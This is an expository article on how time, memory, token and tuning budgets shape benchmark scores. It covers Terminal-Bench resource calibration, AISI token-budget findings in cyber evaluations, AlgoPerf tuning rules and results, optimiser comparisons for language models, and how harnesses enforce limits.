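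Tight limits favour agents that write efficient code, and generous limits favour agents that make good use of tools that need a lot of time and memory. An organiser may want to test either ability, but readers need to know the limits to interpret a score.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. Anthropic varied only the memory, on 227 problems with ten runs each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. These tasks need fewer resources, so fewer runs come close to the limit.

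Anthropic found an effect in the same direction, but of varying size, in several of its own models and did not test others rigorously, so it is uncertain how far the results apply beyond Claude. Terminal-Bench's recommended amounts cover both processor and memory, so the main result does not separate their effects. The company also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

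The success rate did not change significantly up to 3×, though it rose by a little under 2 points between 1× and 3×. If the p-value of 0.40 refers to that difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.5 to +6.5 points, so a 3× limit could still make the benchmark several points easier. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 20 times as many runs.

### A procedure for calibrating a limit

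Anthropic recommends specifying both numbers for each task and choosing the gap between them by experiment. Its approach extends to time limits, and a full calibration could go as follows:

1. Run several methods that tackle the tasks in different ways, with far more time and memory than they should need. Include the reference solution if there is one.
2. For each task, record the peak memory and finishing time of the successful runs. Failed runs are a poor guide, because a stuck run will use whatever it gets.
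3. Set the guaranteed allocation to cover ordinary use, and pick several candidate hard limits, such as one, two, three and five times that amount.
4. Repeat the runs at each candidate limit without changing anything else, and record the score and the rate of infrastructure errors.
5. Choose the limit that fits the purpose of the benchmark, publish it, and repeat the calibration when methods with new habits arrive.

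The rule for the fifth step depends on the purpose of the limit. Anthropic advises choosing a hard limit at which the score is within noise of the score at the guaranteed allocation. This removes many accidental crashes while still putting pressure on agents to economise. If the limit should only stop runaway runs, it makes more sense to compare the score with the score under no limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of 3× the guaranteed allocation meets the first rule but probably not the second, since the score was almost 4 points higher without a limit than at 3×.

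Suppose 200 runs succeed with a 24-hour time limit and 198 of them finish within six hours. A six-hour limit would lose 1% of the successes, which is acceptable for a runaway limit unless the lost runs all belong to one method. They often will, because some methods are consistently slower than others, so the organiser should count the lost runs for each method separately.

Choosing a time limit by how many runs finish can bias a comparison. *AMLB* describes an earlier comparison of AutoML systems whose organisers chose 15 minutes because most of the tools returned a result within that time on at least 70% of the datasets. The missing results probably came from the harder datasets, so a tool could look better than its rivals by returning no result on datasets where all the tools do badly.

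Developers still use very different settings on the same benchmark. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page that summarises published scores, lists a guaranteed allocation of 1× and a hard limit of 3× for the 82% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Laguna coding models gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processors and 48 GB of memory, compared with 2 processors and 8 GB for tasks from their other benchmarks. Scores from two such set-ups could differ by a few points even for the same model.

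### Calibration in Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's organisers needed several rounds to get their limits right. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach, sometimes the reference solution, to finish consistently. The organisers corrected these tasks and others that had outdated downloads or misleading instructions. Most of the agents they retested improved, one by 12.1%. The published averages combine all three kinds of correction, so they do not show how much the resource changes contributed.

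Version 3.0 had a similar problem on a wider scale. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, a contributor to the benchmark, explains that agents failed some tasks because the budget was too small, not because they were incapable of the work. The review before release missed this, even though it included trial runs and a check that the reference solution passed. The organisers found the problem only when they looked at what agents had done across the whole set of tasks.

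For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the organisers followed Anthropic's approach. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom, then chose time, processor and memory settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task in Terminal-Bench now has a time limit of eight hours. McFadyen and colleagues report that the limits in version 2.0 varied by task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes.

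Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, as should be the case when a limit is meant to stop runaway runs. A flat limit is also simple and wastes little machine time as long as most runs finish early, though a single stuck run can occupy a machine for the full eight hours.

One model, Claude Sonnet 5, still sometimes reached the time limit or the maximum length of a single output. Terminal-Bench reports that it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The organisers had not turned on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which might have helped. So a limit that has no effect on most models can still lower the score of a model that uses many more tokens.

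Scores under generous time limits also don't reflect large differences in cost. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8%, but Terminal-Bench found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens. A benchmark with such limits therefore has to report cost separately if readers use it to choose which model to pay for.

### Scoring at several budgets

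An organiser who cannot justify a single limit can publish scores at several. Ideally, a benchmark would record what *AMLB* calls anytime performance, the score a method would get if it stopped at any given moment. Many AutoML systems cannot report this, and recording it might take resources away from the search. *AMLB* therefore approximates it by running each system with a one-hour limit and again with a four-hour limit.

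Campero Jurado and colleagues point out that nobody gave a reason for choosing those two values. The three additional hours improved scores only slightly, and AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every comparison at both limits. *AMLB* suggests that the range of models the other systems search holds them back, in which case more time won't help them catch up.

The four-hour runs failed more often, running out of memory as well as time. The systems may have kept more models in memory or built larger ones as they went on. An organiser who raises the time limit should therefore check whether the memory limit is still high enough.

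Testing at two limits can show that curves cross between them, but not where. A third limit helps locate the crossing, as *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) shows. The study tested ten language models on four Kaggle data-science competitions. Each model worked as an agent in the same scaffold and had to produce a prediction file within 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. The reported score is the median of five successful runs.

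The winner changed with the time limit in one competition, about bank customers who close their accounts. MiniMax-M2.1 had the best median at 240 seconds (0.9267 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and GPT-OSS 120B had the best at 1,200 seconds (0.9280). The leading models' scores were so close that the change could be due to chance. In another competition, about predicting visitor numbers for shops, MiniMax-M2.1 won at all three limits.

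The ten models and four competitions give 40 score curves, each with three scores. In 23 of these curves, the score never got worse as the time limit increased, compared with about 7 expected if the scores were in random order. Extra time evidently helps, but five runs per point are too few for a reliable curve for each model.

The design has two further weaknesses. Pinchuk gave agents different instructions at each limit, and those for 1,200 seconds concentrated on XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data, so a better score at that limit may come from the instructions rather than the extra time. The main leaderboard also takes each model's best relative score across the three limits, so it does not show whether a model does well in four minutes or needs twenty.

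One set of runs can sometimes provide scores at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave each agent a large token budget and recorded when it first submitted its best answer. The score at any smaller budget is the average over all runs, counting only the best answers submitted within that budget. This works if the method would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget, so it doesn't work for AutoGluon or for an agent that knows its deadline, because these would have planned differently with less time.

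Such methods need a separate run at each limit, but the extra running time is modest if the limits increase by a constant factor. Runs of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours take 5.25 hours in total, 31% more than the four-hour run alone.

### Finding the most a system can do

A tight limit does the most harm when the aim is to find out what a system can do at its best, for example whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. If the model fails within 2 million tokens, it may lack the ability or it may have needed more tokens, so only a success under a tight limit settles the question.

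The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on its own hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and reported the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the main expense came from the number of tasks and repetitions.

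The gains were larger in a harder test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Later work suggests why. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

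The token limit has a large effect on the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on hacking tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Some of the longer tasks must be beyond these models for reasons other than the token limit. If tokens were the only limit and the number needed rose in direct proportion to human working time, 20 times as many tokens would extend the horizon 20-fold. The estimated increase was about sevenfold. In AISI's fit, the number of tokens needed rises in direct proportion to working time or slightly more slowly, and a slower rise would predict an increase of more than 20-fold.

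It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond hacking. AISI mentions results from METR suggesting that very large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks. The raw gains reported by McFadyen and colleagues seem to support this, since Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points beyond the usual budgets. But those budgets were already large, and the researchers increased them by only 37%.

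McFadyen and colleagues have a better measure for this purpose, the rate of improvement at the end of the tested range:

rate at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a rate below 1 as weak growth, so the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. Dividing each of their average gains by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased puts the gains on the same scale and changes the order of the benchmarks.

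| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench moves from a distant third to second, ahead of Humanity's Last Exam. The conversion assumes a steady rate, and the Terminal-Bench figure extrapolates from a small and uncertain gain. But the higher ranking is consistent with the curves, which show all six models still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, at the other extreme, more tokens would be wasted unless the agent used them differently.

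AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether raising the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the March tests, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless runs. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest.

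Choosing the limits with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model can do. Suppose 100 attempts cost $2 each under a small budget and produce 20 successes, and cost $6 each under a large budget and produce 28. Each success costs $10 under the small budget and about $21 under the large one, but the small budget misses eight successes that an attacker with more money could achieve.

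Some organisers remove the limits. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced three very large programming projects, such as building a graphics renderer from scratch, with no restrictions on time, memory or processors. Its organisers still had to decide when to end their own trials, and they reported results after 12 hours. One agent passed 96.4% of the tests for an older version of the graphics standard but only 20.5% for the newer version. Even without an official limit, a score depends on how much time and money somebody spent, so it is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

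A tight limit can also be useful even in tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to fail in order to estimate its time horizon. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one of its test series because recent models succeed so often without it that their horizons can't be calculated. The limit understates what the models can do, but AISI accepts this to get figures it can compare across models.

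The token limit also affects comparisons over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI found that the trend in time horizons among models from the preceding year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A series with a low limit can therefore rank models consistently and still underestimate how fast they are improving.

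## Counting the compute spent on tuning

The limits discussed so far apply to the scored run. Before that run, a team has to choose the method's settings, usually by training with several combinations and comparing the results. The compute spent on this search is the tuning budget. If the team runs 20 trials of 10 hours each and then a scored run of 10 hours, the reported 10 hours are about a twentieth of the 210 hours it used.

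Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training, are a clear example of why tuning requires a search. Their most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and takes many more steps if it is too low. The best value depends on the model and the data, and in practice people find it by trying several.

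In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse optimisers perform when the same settings are used for every task. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four common optimisers on eight training tasks, then picked the combination for each that did least badly across all eight. For NadamW, this combination was 16.9% worse on one task than the best combination for that task. For the other three optimisers, the figure was between 19.5% and 23.9%.

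A new method therefore looks better than it is if its developers tune it carefully but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that several papers proposing a replacement for AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, had run AdamW with the learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast at training a model with 100 million parameters. Some of those papers had claimed a speedup of the same size for their new optimiser.

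A well-tuned baseline can still be unfair if its developers tuned it for a different goal. Dahl and colleagues trained an image network with AdamW, using a learning rate that fell gradually over the planned length of the run. The median error was 22.7% for runs of 186,666 steps and 22.6% for runs of 233,333 steps. A team that wanted the lowest possible error would publish the longer run. A new method that matched it in 20% fewer steps would then seem faster, although AdamW can reach almost the same error with a schedule shortened by that amount.

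### The expected best score after n trials

In 2019, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to show how a method's score depends on the tuning budget. A team runs N trials with randomly chosen settings and sorts the scores from worst to best, s₁ to s_N. The expected best score of n trials is then

E(n) = sum over i of sᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that sᵢ is the highest of n random draws from the N scores. It equals the probability that all n draws are among the i lowest scores, (i/N)ⁿ, minus the probability that they are all among the i−1 lowest, ((i−1)/N)ⁿ.

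Suppose method A scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 in five trials, and method B scores 30, 50, 66, 74 and 80. With n = 2, the bracketed terms are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The expected best score for B is therefore (30 × 1 + 50 × 3 + 66 × 5 + 74 × 7 + 80 × 9) / 25 = 69.9.

| Trials | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 60.0 | A |
| 2 | 72.8 | 69.9 | A |
| 3 | 73.2 | 74.0 | B |
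| 5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | B |

Method A is better for someone who can run only one or two trials, and method B is better for someone who can run three or more. A paper that reported only the best of five trials would give 74 for A and 80 for B, and readers couldn't tell that B usually does worse on the first try.

The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, so its estimate for five trials is below the best score those trials produced. Drawing without replacement, as in the pass@k calculation for code generation, removes this bias. Neither version can account for scores better than the best one observed, so a curve based on five trials is very rough at its upper end.

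The curve also depends on the search space, the range of values from which the trials are drawn. Dahl and colleagues compared a broad range for AdamW with a narrower one inside it, running 100 trials in each and simulating a budget of 20. The narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks, with an error of 23.3% instead of 24.3% for one image network and 22.0% instead of 23.6% for another. With unlimited trials, the broad range would do at least as well, since it contains every setting in the narrow one. A researcher could unintentionally weaken a baseline by searching too broad a range for the number of trials available.

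### How AlgoPerf charges for tuning

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf to deal with these problems. It is a competition for training algorithms, run by a working group of MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf. An entry may control how the parameters are updated, how training data is selected and how strongly the regularisation already built into a model is applied. The benchmark fixes everything else, including the models and datasets. The first version had eight tasks, called workloads: one each in advert click prediction, MRI reconstruction, molecular property prediction and translation, and two each in image classification and speech recognition.

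AlgoPerf measures the wall-clock time an entry needs to reach a target score on a fixed machine, originally one with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. A target is necessary because the error curves of two training runs often cross several times, so which run is faster depends on when training counts as complete. To set each target, the organisers ran 200 trials with each of four standard optimisers, repeated the best combination of optimiser and settings 20 times with different random seeds, and took the median result.

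There are two separate contests, which differ in how they account for tuning. These were the rules for the first competition:

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | A search space, or a list of five combinations | None for the user to choose |
| Runs in each study | Five trials, of which the fastest counts | One |
| Repetition | Five studies, of which the median counts | Five studies, of which the median counts |
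| Time limit per run | 2.1 to 21.5 hours, depending on the workload | Three times as long |
| Tuning time in the score | Only that of the fastest trial | All of it |

External tuning represents a team with five machines that tries five combinations at once. Only the fastest trial counts toward the score, and no entry can have more than five trials. The 2023 design allowed 20, but the organisers reduced the number, mainly to save compute. Self-tuning represents a team with one machine. An entry can use the same settings everywhere or experiment during training, but time spent experimenting counts toward its score.

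An entry that does not reach the target within the time limit receives an infinite time for that run. The score for a workload is the median of five studies, so an entry must succeed in at least three of them to get a finite score.

To score an entry across workloads, AlgoPerf first divides its time on each one by the fastest entry's time. A workload with ratio r adds (4 − r)/3 to the total, or nothing if r is 4 or more, and the final score is the average over all workloads. For example, an entry that is fastest on four of eight workloads, takes twice as long as the fastest on two and misses the target on the other two scores (4 × 1 + 2 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.67. The score is equivalent to the area under what Dahl and colleagues call a performance profile, a curve showing the share of workloads on which an entry comes within each multiple of the fastest time.

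### The first results

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported the results of the first competition, which attracted 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest, taking on average about 28% less time than the baseline, a tuned version of NadamW. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest and was the only entry to beat that contest's baseline, taking about 8% less time.

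These averages are generous to entries that missed a target, because they treat the target as reached when the time ran out. CASPR Adaptive came third by average time saved, at 24%, but eighth by AlgoPerf score because it earned credit on only four of the eight workloads. Entries missed the target in 21% of the combinations of entry and workload in external tuning, and in 37% in self-tuning. These figures include altered versions of the workloads that the organisers used to check for overfitting. Only one entry reliably trained ResNet-50, one of the two image networks, although several others came close.

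Shampoo's win in the external-tuning contest also depended on one workload, the molecular task. Without it, Schedule-Free AdamW would have overtaken Shampoo by 0.81 to 0.77, while removing any other workload left Shampoo in first place. This Schedule-Free AdamW entry used a list of five hyperparameter combinations and was separate from the one that won the self-tuning contest.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also compared the winners of the two contests on the seven workloads that both trained successfully. Shampoo was about 24% faster than the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW, but it had five attempts in each study instead of one. The self-tuning winner was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, which also had five attempts. For a team with a single machine, the self-tuning winner would probably have been a better choice than Shampoo or the baseline.

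The entry NadamW Sequential shows how much time tuning takes when all of it counts. It tried three fixed hyperparameter combinations one after another in the same run. On the advert workload it needed 2.96 times the external-tuning time limit, while the self-tuning baseline needed 0.75 times that limit. On average across the workloads, it took almost twice as long as the baseline.

Scoring everything took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. An external-tuning entry needed 3,469 hours on average and a self-tuning entry 1,847. With the original 20 trials, the external-tuning part alone would have taken roughly 150,000 hours instead of about 38,000. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest using three studies instead of five, which would save 40%, and dropping the altered workloads, which hardly changed the ranking.

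### Making JAX and PyTorch comparable

Entrants could write their algorithms in JAX or PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for neural networks. Every workload therefore had to exist in both frameworks, and differences between the two versions could be mistaken for differences between algorithms.

Some differences between JAX and PyTorch affected the mathematics. For example, the two frameworks set a layer's initial weights differently by default, and JAX's default for one common function is an approximation, while PyTorch calculates it exactly. The organisers had to find such defaults and make them match.

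Other differences affected only speed. PyTorch had custom GPU code for one type of layer, which made a speech workload run twice as fast as in JAX until JAX received similar code. PyTorch, in turn, became much faster after the organisers moved to version 2.0, which can compile a model into more efficient code. They found that compiling the loss function as well as the model made a large difference on several workloads.

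Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated how long the same AdamW baseline would take in each framework. On the advert workload, PyTorch initially needed 213 minutes and JAX 127. After the improvements, PyTorch needed 122 and JAX 136. The remaining gaps are at most about 12%, and neither framework is always faster.

The framework probably didn't give Schedule-Free AdamW its 8% lead, although the winner ran in PyTorch and its baseline ran in JAX. A 12% gap is larger than that lead, but the gaps mostly cancel out over the eight workloads, on which PyTorch averaged about 2% slower than JAX. On any single workload, however, a lead of a few percent may come from the framework.

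### Batch size and memory

AlgoPerf lets entrants vary one setting between workloads, the batch size, which is the number of examples processed together in a training step. A larger batch makes better use of a GPU's parallel processors but needs more memory. Algorithms also differ in how much memory they need, because some store more information about earlier steps than others. Entrants can therefore choose the largest batch that fits on the benchmark's GPUs.

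This is sensible, since anyone using the algorithm would do the same, but it makes the result depend on the card's memory. Suppose the model and the algorithm's stored information take 4 GB with algorithm A and 8 GB with algorithm B, and each example takes 0.1 GB more. On a V100 with 16 GB, A can process 120 examples at once and B can process 80, so A's batch is 50% larger. On a card with 40 GB, the batches are 360 and 320, so A's is only 12.5% larger, and B may win on this card even if it loses on the V100.

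Batch size may also explain a disagreement between two large comparisons of optimisers for language models. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than Mars, a variant of AdamW, while a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which need batches of at least 400,000 tokens to run efficiently. Semenov and colleagues appear to have used one to eight GPUs, and their most thoroughly tuned experiments had batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisier updates, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. Cluster size could therefore plausibly influence which algorithm seems best, though this explanation comes from an initial investigation and the two teams also tuned their methods differently.

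### The 2026 round of AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf has since moved to new hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a machine with four 40 GB A100 GPUs. The organisers also added a language-modelling workload, adjusted the time limits and reduced the self-tuning allowance from 3 times the basic limit to 1.5 times. Results from the first competition justified the reduction, because the self-tuning winner never needed the extra time on any workload it trained successfully.

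An improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first among 13 entries, reaching the target on six of the nine workloads. All 13 were self-tuning, so the round does not test whether Shampoo's win with external tuning would hold after the hardware change.

Second place went to an entry based on AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past updates to AdamW. The entry was supposed to phase in that average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the average came twelfth.

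Muon's two entries show that settings can matter more than programming. The PyTorch version scored 0.423 and the JAX version 0.285. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time to find out why. Moving from JAX to PyTorch added 0.012, dividing Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs added 0.017, and switching to the PyTorch entry's settings added 0.109. These gains depend somewhat on the order of the changes, since dividing the calculations added 0.040 with the better settings, but the settings still account for most of the gap.

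The official rules' infinite penalty for a missed target also had a large effect on Muon's ranking. When the researchers made every target 12% easier, the PyTorch version rose from sixth place to first, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets.

### Faster optimisers for language models

AlgoPerf's models are small compared with modern language models. In a study that first appeared in 2025, Wen and colleagues at Stanford examined optimisers for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. Most papers proposing new optimisers had claimed that their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. The study compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

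They tuned in three stages:

1. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of data, and continued to tune only those.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for the largest model, where a full search would have been too expensive.

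They measured an optimiser's speed by how many tokens of training text it needed to reach a given error. If a new optimiser needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were Muon, Soap and Kron, which use matrix multiplication to adjust the update for a whole layer, while AdamW scales the update for each parameter separately. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest model, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest models also did no better on ordinary language tests when trained with the new optimisers, averaging 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

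The advantage is even smaller when measured in time. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the extra work per step below 10%, and they leave that work out of the comparison. A method that reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 but takes nearly 10% longer per step saves almost no time.

The best optimiser also changed with the length of training. Muon led with one to four times the usually recommended amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Comparing unfinished runs was also misleading, because the optimisers' ranking could change as the learning rate fell towards the end.

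Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the advantage shrinks. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they found that Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as a model gets wider, and found that the speedup quickly disappeared with the wrong rules.

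Small errors in tuning could account for this disagreement. Qiu and colleagues point out that a language model's error falls very slowly with compute, in some estimates as compute to the power of −0.05. A 2% change in error then corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute, and the difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 1.4 corresponds to a difference of only about 1.2% in error. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for the largest model with a full search, but only for AdamW. If the prediction was slightly worse for Muon, the study would have understated Muon's advantage at that size. The two teams also used different training data, so tuning may not be the whole explanation.

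*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for a new variant that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though both runs used hand-picked settings. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon reached a lower error than AdamW while using batches twice as large. This is good evidence that Muon works at a large scale, but it doesn't measure the speedup under equal tuning.

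A lower error after pretraining may not last through fine-tuning, a further stage of training for a particular use. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW overtook Muon after fine-tuning when models had enough pretraining data, and that larger models needed less data per parameter for this to happen. Tuning for pretraining error can therefore favour an optimiser that does worse on what users care about, performance after fine-tuning.

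### Methods with more settings

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials puts methods with many settings at a disadvantage. Suppose a trial succeeds only if every setting falls in the correct half of its range. A random trial then succeeds with probability 1/8 for a method with three settings and 1/128 for one with seven. With 20 trials, the first method has a 93% chance of at least one success, and the second has about a 15% chance.

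Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 100 random combinations for each of four methods on all nine workloads. They measured speed as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target. When a run missed the target, they estimated how long it would have taken to reach it, and counted its speed as zero if the estimate was more than twice the time limit.

| Method | Settings searched | Speed with one combination for all workloads | Speed with the best combination for each workload | Combinations with a speed of 0.2 or less |
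|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| NadamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

DiLoCo was the best choice with up to five trials because it worked with almost any combination of settings. With more trials, NadamW and Muon overtook it, as method B overtook method A in the example above. Muon was clearly the fastest when each workload was tuned separately, but NadamW was slightly faster when all workloads had to share one combination.

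The number of settings is only a rough guide to how hard a method is to tune. AdEMAMix, which has the most settings, had the most failures and needed far more trials to do well, but DiLoCo has one more setting than NadamW and failed far less often. Wen and colleagues also found that many settings hardly affect the result. A fairer budget would have to reflect how sensitive a method is to its settings, which nobody knows before running the trials.

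Equal budgets are still reasonable for a benchmark that advises users, because a user with time for only five trials is worse off with a method that needs 50. Developers can also adapt to a small budget by fixing the less important settings or, as Shampoo's developers did in AlgoPerf, by supplying five combinations that work well on different problems. This defence fails when the organiser chooses the search spaces, because a poor result may reflect the organiser's choice of ranges. Trials, like evaluations, can also use different amounts of compute. A cap in hours, like the one in SRBench, corrects for that but gives slow methods fewer trials.

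If the aim is to find out how good a method can become, it makes more sense to tune each one until further trials stop helping, as Wen and colleagues did for their smaller models. Methods with more settings then receive more compute, which the comparison should report. One track of the nanoGPT speedrun, a community contest, does not count tuning compute at all. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company whose agents have taken part, the track fixes the model and data and ranks entries by the number of steps the final run needs to reach a target.

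How much tuning should count also depends on how often people can reuse the settings. Suppose a method needs five 8-hour trials, the best of which produces a usable model. Each further model takes 8 hours, while a tuning-free alternative takes 10 hours per model. The tuned method takes 40 hours to produce its first model, and its total compute time matches the alternative's only at the sixteenth model. This assumes the settings keep working. In one experiment by Dahl and colleagues, a small change to an image network raised its error from 3.8% to 7.3% when trained with Nesterov, a common optimiser. A new search over learning rates did not fix this. The error came back down only when they gradually raised the learning rate at the start of training, which added another setting to tune.

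## Enforcing the limits and scoring runs that break them

Once an organiser has set the budget and decided what counts toward it, software has to stop the runs that reach it. The harness can rely on each method to stop itself, interrupt it from outside, or have the operating system restrict it. Each of these can fail without showing in the scores.

### Ways to apply a limit

| Mechanism | How it works | How it can fail |
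|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The harness tells the method its limit and trusts it to stop | The method ignores the limit or applies it to only part of the work |
| Check between steps | The program looks at the clock before each new step | A step that starts just before the deadline can run for any length of time |
| Stop signal | The operating system sends the process a signal at the deadline | The process reacts late, or processes it has started carry on |
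| External process | A separate program watches the run and kills it | Other processes survive, and the run may leave no result |
| Operating-system control | The system limits memory and cores for a whole group of processes | Shared clusters may not permit it, and it misses work on other machines |

A method can plan around a time limit that it receives as a parameter. *AMLB* gives each AutoML system its limit, then allows an undisclosed extra hour for loading data, making predictions and cleaning up. It records a timeout only after that hour has also passed, so a run with a one-hour limit can last two hours and still count. Some systems never exceeded the limit by more than a few minutes, others regularly did, and several consistently stopped long before it.

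Many AutoML systems search for a good model and then retrain the best one on all the training data, and this final fit can push a run over its time limit. FLAML, which is designed for small budgets, applies its limit to the search but not to the final fit. When Zhang and Zhao (2026) gave it 60 seconds per dataset in *Winning by Peeking*, it ran over on every dataset and once took 689 seconds.

Memory and core limits are also unreliable when methods are left to enforce them. *Benchmarking AutoGluon using Ray* (Thomas, 2025) describes AutoGluon's memory setting as a soft limit that runs occasionally exceed. Some systems in *AMLB* also ignore the limits on cores and memory, so the organisers rent machines that have only the permitted amount of each.

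A system that checks the clock only between steps can exceed its time limit, because the check cannot interrupt a step already under way. Zhang and Zhao's own small AutoML system, Orcetra, checked whether any time remained before it trained each candidate model. If it began training a large model just before the limit, it finished that model however long it took. In a sweep of 1,635 datasets with a 30-second limit, the median run took 38 seconds and the longest took 4,653 seconds, or about 78 minutes.

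SRBench stops runs with SIGALRM, a signal the operating system sends when a timer runs out. A process that doesn't handle this signal ends at once and loses any unsaved results. A Python program can set up a function that saves its best result first, but Python calls this function only between its own instructions, so a long calculation in compiled code delays it. This could affect SRBench, because 13 of the methods that Aldeia and colleagues list are written in C++, C, Haskell or Julia, and the harness calls them through Python.

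Linux can also stop a process that exceeds a limit on its own CPU time or memory. *Benchmarking and Resource Measurement* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2015) points out that this limit applies to each process separately. A program that starts several others, called child processes, can use the full allowance in each one. If one child breaks the limit, Linux stops only that child, and the main program may start it again.

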